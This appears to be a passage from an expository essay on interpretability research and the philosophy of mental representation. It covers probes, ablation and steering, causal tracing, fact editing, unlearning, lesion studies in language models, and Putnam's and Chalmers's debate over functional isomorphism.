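To test whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers change the activation and observe the output. Let *h* be the activation and *v* a direction of length 1. Ablation removes whatever lies along the direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*.

Steering adds a chosen amount α of it:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

In the earlier example, a true statement has the activation (3, 1) and the truth direction is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 2.6, so ablation gives (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08), whose dot product with the direction is 0. The false statement had a dot product of −1, so 0 is closer to false than to true rather than neutral between them. One can instead set the dot product to its average over many inputs, which is 0.8 if these two statements are typical.

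If ablating a direction makes the model worse at telling true statements from false ones, this suggests that the model was relying on something along that direction. Steering shows that the model responds to changes along the direction, but it is weaker evidence about what the model normally does, because a researcher can make these changes larger than any ordinary input would.

Ablating one direction may also leave much of the information in place. Suppose, as before, that a network encodes truth *t* along (1, 0) and formality *f* along (0.6, 0.8), so that the activation is (*t* + 0.6*f*, 0.8*f*). The best probe for truth uses the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is (1, −0.75) scaled to length 1. Ablating this direction leaves (0.6*t* + *f*) × (0.6, 0.8). Truth is still there, mixed with formality, and a new probe could recover it fairly well if formality varied little. Ablating (1, 0) instead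 leaves (0, 0.8*f*), which contains nothing about truth and still determines formality.

Harding's test of use guards against this by counting an intervention as ablating a property only if it makes every plausible probe for that property less certain, as measured by the entropy of the probe's predictions. For example, if the intervention lowers a probe's probability that a statement is true from 95% to 60%, the entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.97 bits. A probe is plausible if it might resemble what later layers do. Harding suggests considering only the smallest linear probes that reach a given accuracy, but grants that nobody has a full account of which probes count as plausible.

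The intervention must also preserve information about other properties. Harding imagines BERT, an early language model from Google, filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly giving "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If BERT uses information about which nouns are singular, removing that information should make the two probabilities roughly equal. But removing the information about which noun is the subject could have the same effect. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give about the same predictions after the intervention as before.

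The absence of an effect is harder to interpret. A house set on fire by lightning and burning grease at the same time would still burn down if only one of them occurred, and Yetman points out that networks often have this kind of redundancy. To test for it, a researcher can run a network on the same input as often as necessary, removing each suspected cause separately and then both together.

### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

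Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. The suggestion makes sense only if some state of BERT can indicate a verb when the word is a noun. For Harding, such a state is wrong because it leads the later layers to process the input as if it had a property it lacks. One could test the suggestion by changing the state to indicate a noun and checking whether BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical.

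Yetman rejects this criterion because an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. Someone who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost. Someone whose map is correct only about the highways will do well if they keep to the highways. Whether a representation leads to success therefore depends on the algorithm that uses it, and misrepresentation by itself explains nothing. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state, even though nobody can know something false.

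This is right about explanation, but it doesn't seem to refute Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible. The highway map meets the criterion, since most of the map is wrong. Knowledge meets it too, because the state that makes up someone's knowledge could have existed while the facts were different, and we would then have called it a false belief.

The possibility of error matters for deciding what a state represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in the 1980s. In poor light, a horse activates the state that dogs usually activate. Either the system has misrepresented the horse as a dog, or it has correctly represented something like "dog, or horse in poor light". Correlation cannot decide between these interpretations, because the state correlates with both.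 The truth direction has the same problem. If a false but widely believed statement falls on the "true" side, the direction may be misrepresenting the statement as true or correctly representing it as widely believed.

Level 1 of Baker and colleagues' scheme does not allow for misrepresentation. At level 2, a response can be an error relative to what the researcher takes the task to be. If a brain area's task is to identify people, responding to an electrical outlet as it does to faces is an error. Level 3 adds the possibility of misuse. Someone wearing glasses that shift the visual scene sideways will reach to the wrong side of a cup, although their visual system still has good information about where the cup is. Yetman's traveller with the map the wrong way round is another example of misuse. A language model might similarly have the right state at layer 15 and still give the wrong answer,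 perhaps because it was instructed to lie.

Claims about belief need stricter standards. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. The possibility of error is not listed separately, but accuracy implies it, since only something that could be inaccurate can be held to that standard. Coherence is also a practical check on a truth probe, because a probe that scores "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" alike is not measuring truth. In earlier work, which Yetman describes, the same two authors trained probes on a language model's activations for true and false statements, and the probes were between 72% and 97% accurate. On negated versions of the statements, their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance.

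### One direction under each account

The table applies the conditions to the difference-of-averages direction.

| Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Information | Met. It predicts truth on subjects it was not derived from. |
| Exploitability, or a usable format | Met. A weighted sum of the activation is enough to recover truth. |
| Use, or a causal role | Supported by the steering score of 0.77, which is not an ablation test. |
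| Robust behaviour | Partly met. The evidence is from short, simple statements. |
| Possibility of error | Met. After steering, the model tends to label false statements TRUE. |

The model therefore represents truth at layer 15 by the standards of levels 1 and 2. It probably does so by level 3 and Yetman's account too, at least for simple statements. Whether it meets Harding's use criterion remains open, because adding a direction does not show what happens once no plausible probe can read truth.

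The logistic-regression direction scored only 0.13 when added, but on Harding's account this doesn't count against the claim, because the vehicle is the whole pattern of activations and this direction is merely a poor way to change it. The direction from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 when added, but it carries little information about truth, so it would not count as a representation of truth on any of the three accounts.

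### Othello-GPT and steering by concept

Othello-GPT is the best-known early case in which researchers tested both information and use. Li and colleagues trained this small language model on transcripts of the board game Othello that listed moves but gave no rules or board positions. Yetman reports that up to 99.99% of the moves it produced were legal. When Li and colleagues retrained it with a quarter of the possible games missing, it still scored 99.98% on ordinary games, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised sequences.

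Probes applied to the activations of a model trained on Othello moves recovered the state of each of the 64 squares (black, white or empty) with an error rate of 1.7%. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) explains why this is not enough to show that the model represents the board. The activations might merely preserve the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello and computed the board from that list. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses a representation of the board.

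In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe worked if it classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the viewpoint of the player to move. When they added a vector at each layer to flip a square between "yours" and "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Yetman takes this to satisfy all four conditions. But the model's use of the board has limits. Late in a game it often computes its move before it has computed the board, probably because almost every empty square is legal by then.

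Othello makes such tests unusually easy, because the rules determine which moves should follow from an altered board. Most concepts in ordinary language have no such rules, so researchers have to judge the text that a steered model writes. *AxBench*, a 2025 comparison of methods by Wu, Arora and colleagues, did this for hundreds of concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers used each method's direction for a concept both to detect the concept in text and to steer the model towards it. A linear probe and the difference of averages detected concepts about equally well, with an average AUROC of 0.94. A language model then scored the steered output from 0 to 2, combining ratings of whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent. The difference of averages scored about 0.24 and the probe about 0.10.

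Marks and Tegmark found that two directions can detect truth equally well but differ greatly in their effect on the model's output, and these results extend that finding to other concepts. A model may still use a concept whose direction scores low for steering. A method that trained a single direction for both detection and steering detected concepts about as well as the other two methods and scored about 0.54 for steering. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89, so the models could express these concepts when prompted.

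### When patching a direction misleads

A successful intervention can also mislead researchers about how a model works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed this for subspace patching, an interchange intervention limited to part of the activation. The researcher replaces the activation's value along some direction with its value on another input, and leaves the rest unchanged.

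Suppose a layer holds the three numbers (*x*, 0, *x*) for an input *x*, and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The output is always *x*, and this value comes from the third number. The first number isn't used, and the second is always 0.

Now let *v* be the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, and patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Their difference is (4, 0, 4), and the part of it along *v* is (2, 2, 0). The patched activation is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if *v* carried the value of *x* to the output. But the third number, which normally carries it, is still 1. The patch worked because *v* combines the first number, which varies with *x* but doesn't affect the output, with the second, which affects the output but is 0 on every ordinary input. The patch therefore changed the output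 through a pathway that the network does not use on any ordinary input.

Ablation can also mislead here. Setting the value along *v* to its average makes the output the same for every input, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that the network depends on *v*. The intervention fails Harding's condition, because a probe that reads the third number is as accurate and as certain as before. It has therefore not ablated *x*, and the change in output is not evidence of use.

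Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI, when it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Patching a direction within one layer changed which name the model gave the higher probability. Most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that later layers cannot read.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad. They gave examples of intuitive and desirable explanations that also satisfy it, so applying it strictly would rule out good explanations as well as bad ones. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Their reply doesn't affect the three-number example, where the patch plainly misidentifies the pathway. The two groups disagree about how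 often that happens in real models, and about whether a direction is suspect merely because later layers ignore part of it. Researchers can guard against this error by checking that the part of the direction that later layers read also varies with the concept on ordinary inputs.

### Representation as a tool of explanation

All these criteria assume that there is a fact about whether a state represents something. Some philosophers think this assumption is wrong about the purpose of representation talk. Frances Egan holds that such talk is a "gloss" on a scientific theory. The theory proper describes a system's states and calculations without mentioning content, and the gloss connects the calculations to the ability that scientists want to explain. For a network, the theory would describe how layer 15 affects later layers, and the gloss "it represents truth" would connect these effects to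 the network's ability to answer questions. Rosa Cao holds that whether something counts as a representation depends partly on the explanatory context and how scientists use it. But Cao also expects that changing a representation will change later behaviour in ways that make sense given its content, so scientists can't count just any state as a representation.

Critics object that such views either deny that there are representations or amount to an ordinary definition of representation after all. In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond tries to avoid this choice by asking what the notion of representation does for science rather than what representation is. Richmond's answer is that the notion lets scientists use the structure of one domain as a model of another. Someone who found an unfamiliar computer on a beach would make progress by treating its voltages as 1s and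 0s and its circuits as logical operations. Historians similarly modelled the parts of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared device, in terms of the motions of the sun and moon.

Richmond considers this a realist view, because the resulting models can be true or false of the system's causal structure. An ecologist can correctly explain a fall in fish numbers by a loss of trees, even though biologists tend to agree that "fish" is not a proper category and that nothing defines a tree. Similarly, a neuroscientist can make true claims about the brain in terms of representations without defining representation. Richmond grants that the account would be hopeless as a definition. One person's hippocampus (a brain area involved in navigation) is an excellent model of another's, but it would be odd to say that each represents the other.

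On this view, misrepresentation is a kind of idealisation. A good model of face recognition covers the cases where people recognise faces, and most failures are deviations that it need not explain. Scientists can still model the failures that interest them, such as people's tendency to see faces in electrical outlets. Whether layer 15 represents truth or common belief then depends on which gives a better causal model of the network. If widely believed falsehoods affect the later layers exactly as truths do, a model in terms of common belief has fewer exceptions, and Richmond would prefer it, other things being equal.

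This makes little practical difference to interpretability. Richmond asks whether the causal model is accurate, and checking that requires much the same interventions as Harding's and Yetman's criteria. The main difference is that Richmond sees no use in also asking whether the state really is a representation. Baker and colleagues reach a similar position because they find so many legitimate notions of representation that they see no point in asking which is the real one. They still think one can ask whether a brain really has the structure a theory attributes to it.

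### What the accounts require of the vehicle

Every account needs a candidate vehicle, since nobody can test whether a system uses a state without specifying the state. Landau and Keren explicitly require anyone who claims that large models represent reality to specify a vehicle. Doing so involves location only in a weak sense. Harding's framework applies to any system that divides into an earlier part that produces the activations and a later part that reads them, and Yetman allows vehicles that extend over several layers. Neither account implies that the rest of the network lacks the representation.

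Some accounts include isomorphism, usually as one option among several. Shea, whose work influenced both Harding and Yetman, requires a relation to the world that the system can exploit, which can be either correlation or structural correspondence. Goldstein and Levinstein list structural isomorphism as one of five conditions drawn from different theories, and argue that language models meet all five. Part of their evidence concerns colour. In an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, which Yetman describes, a language model saw 60 pairs of colour codes and names, then had to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. When the researchers rotated the whole colour space, which changed every pairing but preserved the relations between colours, the figure was 36%. With random pairings it was 13%. This suggests that the model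 uses the structure of colour space, but the experiment tested only behaviour, so it does not identify the vehicle of the representation.

The isomorphism in these theories holds between a representation and what it represents, as between a map and a city, whereas functional isomorphism relates the causal workings of two systems. Neuroscientists do not insist on a spatial match between brain and world. Most say that place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location, represent places, although Poldrack (2020) notes in *The physics of representation* that neighbouring cells need not respond to neighbouring places. Richmond requires an approximate isomorphism between a model and its target, but regards that as true of every explanation that uses a model.

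None of the accounts requires a representation to be identical with its vehicle, and Harding's point that one vehicle can have several contents is a reason not to equate the two. Suppose the same activations represent both which nouns are singular and which noun is the subject. If each representation were identical with the activations, the representations would be identical with each other. But one can be wrong about a sentence while the other is right, so by Leibniz's law they are distinct. Yetman avoids the difficulty by treating a representation as a pair of a vehicle and a content.

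## What localisation claims assert and when they are needed

Every account of representation needs a vehicle, but none specifies how much of the network the vehicle takes up or whether there is only one. A localisation claim is more specific because it attributes a function, such as recalling that the Space Needle is in Seattle, to a particular part of the network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, lists the search for such parts among the field's tasks.

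In a transformer, the parts are usually layers or their components. Each layer has an attention component and a feed-forward network. Attention consists of units called heads, which work in parallel to bring in information from earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

### Decomposition and localisation

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993, reissued 2010), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described a research strategy with two parts, decomposition and localisation. Rabiza explains in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that decomposition means breaking a system into simpler operations or physical parts, and localisation means matching the operations to the parts. Rabiza's example is a 2021 OpenAI study of how an image classifier detects curves. The researchers divided the task into steps in which small striped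 patterns combine into rough lines, these into lines and early curves, and these into curves. They assigned the steps to families of neurons in the first five convolutional layers.

People often begin by looking for one part that performs the whole function. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast could ferment sugar without any living cells, and he attributed fermentation to a single enzyme, which he called zymase. He was right that the juice contained what was needed, but biochemists later found that it was about a dozen enzymes, each catalysing one reaction in a chain. Bechtel and Richardson describe such histories as a move from direct to complex localisation, which assigns a function to an organised set of parts rather than to a single part.

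Knowing where a network does something also leaves open how it does it. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying information processing at three levels: what a system computes, which algorithm it uses, and how that algorithm is implemented. Localisation belongs to the level of implementation, according to He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024). Someone could find the part of a cash register that does the addition and still not know whether it adds in decimal or binary. Likewise, finding the neurons that encode whether a sentence's subject is singular does not show that the model first finds the subject, then works out its number and then picks the verb.

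### What damage shows

The oldest evidence for localisation in the brain comes from injuries. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* explains the reasoning with a parable. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers with hammer damage, picks out the few whose only fault is in the display, and finds that the video card is damaged in all of them. She rightly concludes that the display needs the video card, but she still doesn't know what the card does.

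One ability may also fail before another because it is harder. An injury that slows all thinking slightly might ruin someone's mental arithmetic and leave their small talk intact. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another shows the reverse. In a classic pair of cases, the patient H.M. could repeat a string of digits normally after brain surgery but formed almost no new lasting memories, while K.F. could repeat only one or two digits but learned new material normally. A difference in difficulty cannot explain both patterns, so the two abilities must depend on at least partly different areas, though those areas may also serve other abilities.

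Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this kind of reasoning on a system that engineers understand completely. Using a transistor-level simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, they removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, so a careless researcher might have concluded that a transistor was specialised for Donkey Kong.

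Jonas and Kording call this result "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that have nothing to do with any particular game. But if removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, it is still correct to infer that each game depends on a transistor the other doesn't need. The mistake is to name a part's function after the behaviour that fails without it. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation instead of running a whole game.

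Researchers can run the same experiment on language models. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that particular skills depend on. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. To find the five most important, they could have tested every head, removed the most important one and repeated the process, but this would take 5,120 evaluations of the model. Instead, they switched off random groups of heads about 100 times and used regression to estimate how much each head mattered for school maths problems. Removing the top five heads lowered accuracy on these problems by 41 percentage points, but lowered the average score on four general tests by only 1 point.

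This is good evidence that the model's maths depends on those heads more than its other abilities do. An earlier study had also found that one of these heads tends to attend to the first number in a sum and another to the second. But the five heads are not enough for the model to do maths. When Bair and colleagues kept only the heads specific to a task and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly.

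The conclusion also depends heavily on which other abilities the researchers test. Removing one head in the second layer lowered maths scores by 81 points, more than removing all five maths heads did. Anyone who tested only maths would have taken it for the most important maths head. But removing it also lowered coding scores by 63 points and general scores by 38, and on one coding test the model answered every question with the same function for checking prime numbers. In two smaller Llama models, removing one head reduced scores on a test of hazardous knowledge to chance, so the head might have passed for a store of that knowledge. But removing it also reduced scores on a test of ordinary knowledge to chance. Both tests are multiple-choice, and Bair and colleagues suspect that the head helps the models answer multiple-choice questions.

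### Causal tracing

In a lesion study, researchers remove part of a system and test what it can no longer do. In causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they instead damage the input and test which internal states can repair the output. The method takes three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher records every activation and the probability of the answer "Seattle".
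2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that encode "The Space Needle" as they enter the model. The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but overwrites one activation, at one layer and one position in the text, with its value from the clean run. The rest of the calculation then continues as usual.

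The total effect is the probability of the right answer in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a state is the probability in the restored run minus that in the corrupted run. For example, in one published trace the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect was 0.922. If restoring some state raised the probability to 0.47, its indirect effect would be 0.469, about half of the total. Repeating the restored run for every layer and position shows which states matter.

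Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last piece of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. A second group of important states lay in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model produces its answer there.

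The state at layer 15 is a running total, so a large effect there does not show that layer 15 contributed the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored the outputs of the feed-forward networks and of attention separately. Restoring the feed-forward outputs at the end of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, so they can't separate the effects of those layers.

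Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. They conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well. To test the idea, they developed an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of one feed-forward network so that the subject retrieves a different object, such as Paris instead of Seattle. They took ROME's effectiveness as confirmation.

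The tracing result has also been found in newer kinds of model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same early and late sites in all four models it examined, including diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The early site was weaker in the diffusion models, which suggests that recall is more spread out in them. Researchers disagree about what such a map can be used for.

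### Why tracing does not say where to edit

If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, states correctly. They edited each fact at nine layers, for example to make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They scored an edit 1 if it raised the probability of the new answer to 100%, and 0 if it left that probability unchanged.

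The size of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, which ROME normally edits in this model, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

The average score was above 0.96 at every layer except the last, which may have left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other aims, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, even though much of the variance remained unexplained. The improvement was no larger when the aim was to get the right answer out of a noisy input, as in tracing itself.

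Meng and colleagues compared averages, and on average tracing effects and editing success are both greater in the early to middle layers. The relation disappears at the level of individual facts. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where one can intervene to change its output. An edit can therefore succeed at a layer that does not store the fact. Tracing was still useful as a coarser guide, because ROME works better at the last token of the subject's name, which tracing had identified, than at other positions.

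A successful edit does not establish where a concept is located either. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) starts from an earlier method for making a model more truthful, which trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a truth direction to their outputs. In Alpaca-7B, the method worked much better on those 16 heads than on 16 random ones, which looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

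Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for any set of heads. Editing the 16 selected heads this way worked about as well as editing the whole model, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also edited 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each as effective alone, none of which had an accurate probe. The random heads had done badly at first because the edits were poor, not because the heads were in the wrong place.

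This is a serious problem for arguments from trained edits, because training can apparently produce the desired behaviour through many different parts of the network. A direction computed from averages gives the researcher less freedom, so its success is somewhat better evidence about the place where it was added, though not evidence that the place is unique. The score of 0.77 for the truth direction in LLaMA-2-13B shows that changes at the chosen location affect the model's answers, but changes elsewhere might also affect them.

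### Distributed storage, parallel mechanisms and compensation

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the layers that must process a name before a model can recall a fact about it. For example, with the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they chose a set of layers to process Merkel's name and gave activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates to the layers in between. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", it did not need those in-between layers. They extended the set step by step, skipping as many layers as possible each time.

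The resulting path had an average of 5.9 steps in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial encoding of the name as a step. About a third of the paths in LLaMA and more than three quarters of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. So in most cases no single layer retrieves the fact. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this is why tracing fails to predict which edits succeed. An edit can succeed by changing any stage that the process needs, wherever the knowledge is stored.

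They also conclude that the knowledge itself is stored across several layers. This may well be true, but their evidence supports distributed processing more strongly than distributed storage. As they say, a layer may be necessary because it supplies part of the fact, prepares the name for a later layer, or turns the result into a usable form. The layer stores something about Merkel's mother tongue only in the first case.

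A model may also have more than one way of doing the same thing. Hochman and colleagues found a second path for about 80% of the facts in LLaMA and 83% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended much deeper. In LLaMA they ended at about layer 14 on average, compared with layer 5 for the first paths. The experiments do not show whether the models use the second path in ordinary runs or only could use it. More generally, Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that models use crude heuristics and more sophisticated methods in parallel for the same task. For example, a model might store the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball both as a memorised string of words and as a link between its features for Jordan and for basketball.

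Parallel mechanisms make lesions misleading because removing one alone may change nothing, as in Yetman's example of the house fire with two causes. Removing both would reveal them, but Llama 3.1 8B has 523,776 pairs of heads and many more groups of three or more, so nobody can test them all. The regression that Bair and colleagues used assumes that the effects of removing several heads roughly add up and treats any interaction between them as noise, so it can underestimate the importance of heads that do the same job.

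Compensation has a similar effect, except that the second part contributes little until the first is gone. Researchers studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John found "backup heads" that took over from other heads when these were disrupted. A 2023 study named the general phenomenon the hydra effect. Suppose that a head normally adds 3 points to the score for "Mary", and that a later head adds nothing. If removing the first head makes the later one add 2, the score falls by only 1, which is a third of the first head's usual contribution.

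Brains also compensate for damage, but much of their recovery depends on learning over weeks or months. A model's backup heads take over within a single run, with no change to the weights. Researchers can therefore measure the compensation by comparing the later heads' outputs before and after the lesion, or prevent it by holding those outputs at their original values.

### Which tasks need a location

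Anyone who wants to read, ablate or edit something in a network has to choose where to do it, and the requirements for that location depend on the task.

To read a concept from a network, it is enough to find a place where a probe works. The operator of a truth monitor does not need to know whether the same information is also present ten layers later. But they need to check that one place works for all the statements they want to monitor, because the best layer can differ between topics such as arithmetic and geography.

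To disable a skill, a researcher needs to know which parts of the network it depends on, including any backups. Lesion studies are well suited to this, provided researchers remove the suspected parts together as well as separately, and test the other skills they want to keep.

The results of Hase and colleagues show that the choice of layer matters a great deal when editing a fact. The best way to choose one is to try edits at different layers and compare the results. Tracing each fact first adds very little. It is an open question whether this advice applies to skills and other kinds of learning. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most work on editing concerns facts that link a subject to an object, because these are the easiest to test.

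Erasing information requires the strongest localisation claim, because anything left behind might come back. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) studied this using models in which they had chosen where the information was stored. They took 1,200 fictional people, with email addresses, phone numbers and other details, from an existing dataset, divided them into six groups, and trained the models so that data about each group changed only a random 5% of the eligible weights. In an ordinary model, researchers would have to find the location with another method, and could then check only whether the two methods agree.

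Boglioni and colleagues used these models to test three methods for making a model forget. The best of them, SimNPO, suppressed the email addresses nearly as well as a method that was given the true location of the data, but it was barely better than chance at targeting the weights that held them. On a measure of this targeting, where 0.5 is chance, SimNPO scored 0.515 and the method given the location scored 0.915. They then trained the models on some other people's details to see whether the forgotten addresses would come back. Fewer came back with the method given the location, but for phone numbers and driving licences SimNPO was as resistant as that method.

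Knowing the location can therefore help, though it isn't always necessary. The locations in this experiment were also unusual. They were long lists of individual weights scattered over most of the model, and they were sharply defined only because the training had made them so. Boglioni and colleagues grant that memories in ordinary models may not be very localised.

The claim that a model represents a concept somewhere requires much less than a localisation claim. One state that meets the conditions for representation is enough, even if many others in different layers also meet them, just as a map still represents a city when there is a second copy of it. The finding that random heads can make Alpaca-7B more truthful undermines the claim that truth is located in the 16 selected heads, but it does not cast doubt on whether the model represents truth.

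Showing that a model does not represent something is much harder than showing that it does, because the evidence has to cover every place and format in which the representation might exist. A company that says its model no longer contains someone's phone number needs to show more than the number's absence from the layer where a trace first found it.

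## What functional isomorphism requires

Localisation does not show how a network classifies a statement about a city as true or false. The network might look up the city's country, or it might have memorised the whole statement. To decide between these accounts, we have to match the network's states with the steps of an algorithm. Philosophers of mind have discussed such matches since the 1960s, calling them functional isomorphisms.

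### Putnam's definition

The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that being in pain depends on how an organism's states are organised, regardless of what they are made of. *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975; first published in 1967) describes this organisation with a machine table, which gives the probability of each next state and each output for every combination of state and input. A drinks machine that charges two coins has a very short table, in which every probability is 1.

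| State | Input | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | coin | S₂ | nothing |
| S₂ | coin | S₁ | a drink |

The table doesn't specify what S₁ and S₂ are physically. It defines S₂ only as the state that a coin produces from S₁, and in which another coin releases a drink. The states are more than dispositions to behave in some way, because what the machine does with a coin depends on which state it is in. *Functionalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) makes the same point about belief. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry, so the belief can't be defined by behaviour alone.

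Putnam defines a "Description" of a system as a true statement that the system has states related as in some table. One system can have many Descriptions, so it has a functional organisation only relative to a given Description.

Under Putnam's 1975 definition, quoted in *Putnam's Immaterial Brains and Material Souls* (Murphy, 2025), two systems are functionally isomorphic if an isomorphism between them "makes both of them models for the same psychological theory". Roughly, this means that one theory is true of both systems once we pair up their states. Putnam's example is a pair of computers, one electronic and one made of cogs and wheels. Each state of the electronic computer has a counterpart in the mechanical one, and the counterparts follow each other in the same order. Putnam used such cases to argue that systems with different physical make-ups can share a kind of mental state.

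Two systems can match under one theory and not under another. For example, an electronic drinks machine that records the time of every sale matches a clockwork one under the table above, but not under a theory that includes the records.

### Can a rock implement a program?

Putnam remarked in the 1967 paper that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he used a similar idea to argue against his own earlier theory of mind. Chalmers sets out the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

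A rock's physical states between 12:00 and 12:06 can be mapped onto the states of a traffic light that goes from green to amber to red and back to green. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly. We can call the states it goes through in the first minute *s*₁, those in the second minute *s*₂, and so on up to *s*₆. If "green" means being in *s*₁ or *s*₄, "amber" means *s*₂ or *s*₅, and "red" means *s*₃ or *s*₆, then the rock goes through green, amber, red, green, amber and red, just as the traffic light does. The same method works for any automaton that has finitely many states and takes no input. The philosopher John Searle argued similarly that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar.

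A rock has no suitable inputs and outputs, so for automata that have them, Putnam claimed only that any system that gives the right outputs for its inputs implements the automaton. Chalmers compares a program that always prints 0 with one that works out whether its input is prime and then prints 0 either way. If Putnam is right, the first program implements the second. Putnam's weaker claim would cause more trouble for interpretability, because any network that labels statements correctly would implement every algorithm that labels them correctly, and there would be no further fact about which algorithm it runs.

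### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that the mapping describes only what the rock happened to do. To implement the traffic light, a system must go from amber to red whenever it is in amber, including in circumstances that never arose. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:02, the rock might have entered a state to which the mapping assigns no colour. An implementation also needs counterparts for states that did not occur during those six minutes. If the traffic light has a flashing mode for faults, some state of the rock must correspond to it and lead to the right next state. Some critics object instead that states like "*s*₁ or *s*₄" are unnatural, but Chalmers doesn't rely on this because it is hard to say precisely what makes a state natural.

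These demands are easy to meet. The rock meets them if it contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a fixed sequence of states, and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position it is put in. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the dial supplies unused states. Dial position 1 covers what actually happened, position 2 covers a run that starts in the flashing mode, and so on. Chalmers proves that any system with a clock and a dial implements every finite automaton without inputs. He concludes that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind.

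Adding inputs helps, since the next state must then depend on which input arrives. But a system that records all its past inputs never returns to an earlier state, so one can again assign its states freely to the automaton's states. A person with the right behaviour who carried a video camera and a dial would then implement any automaton that produces that behaviour.

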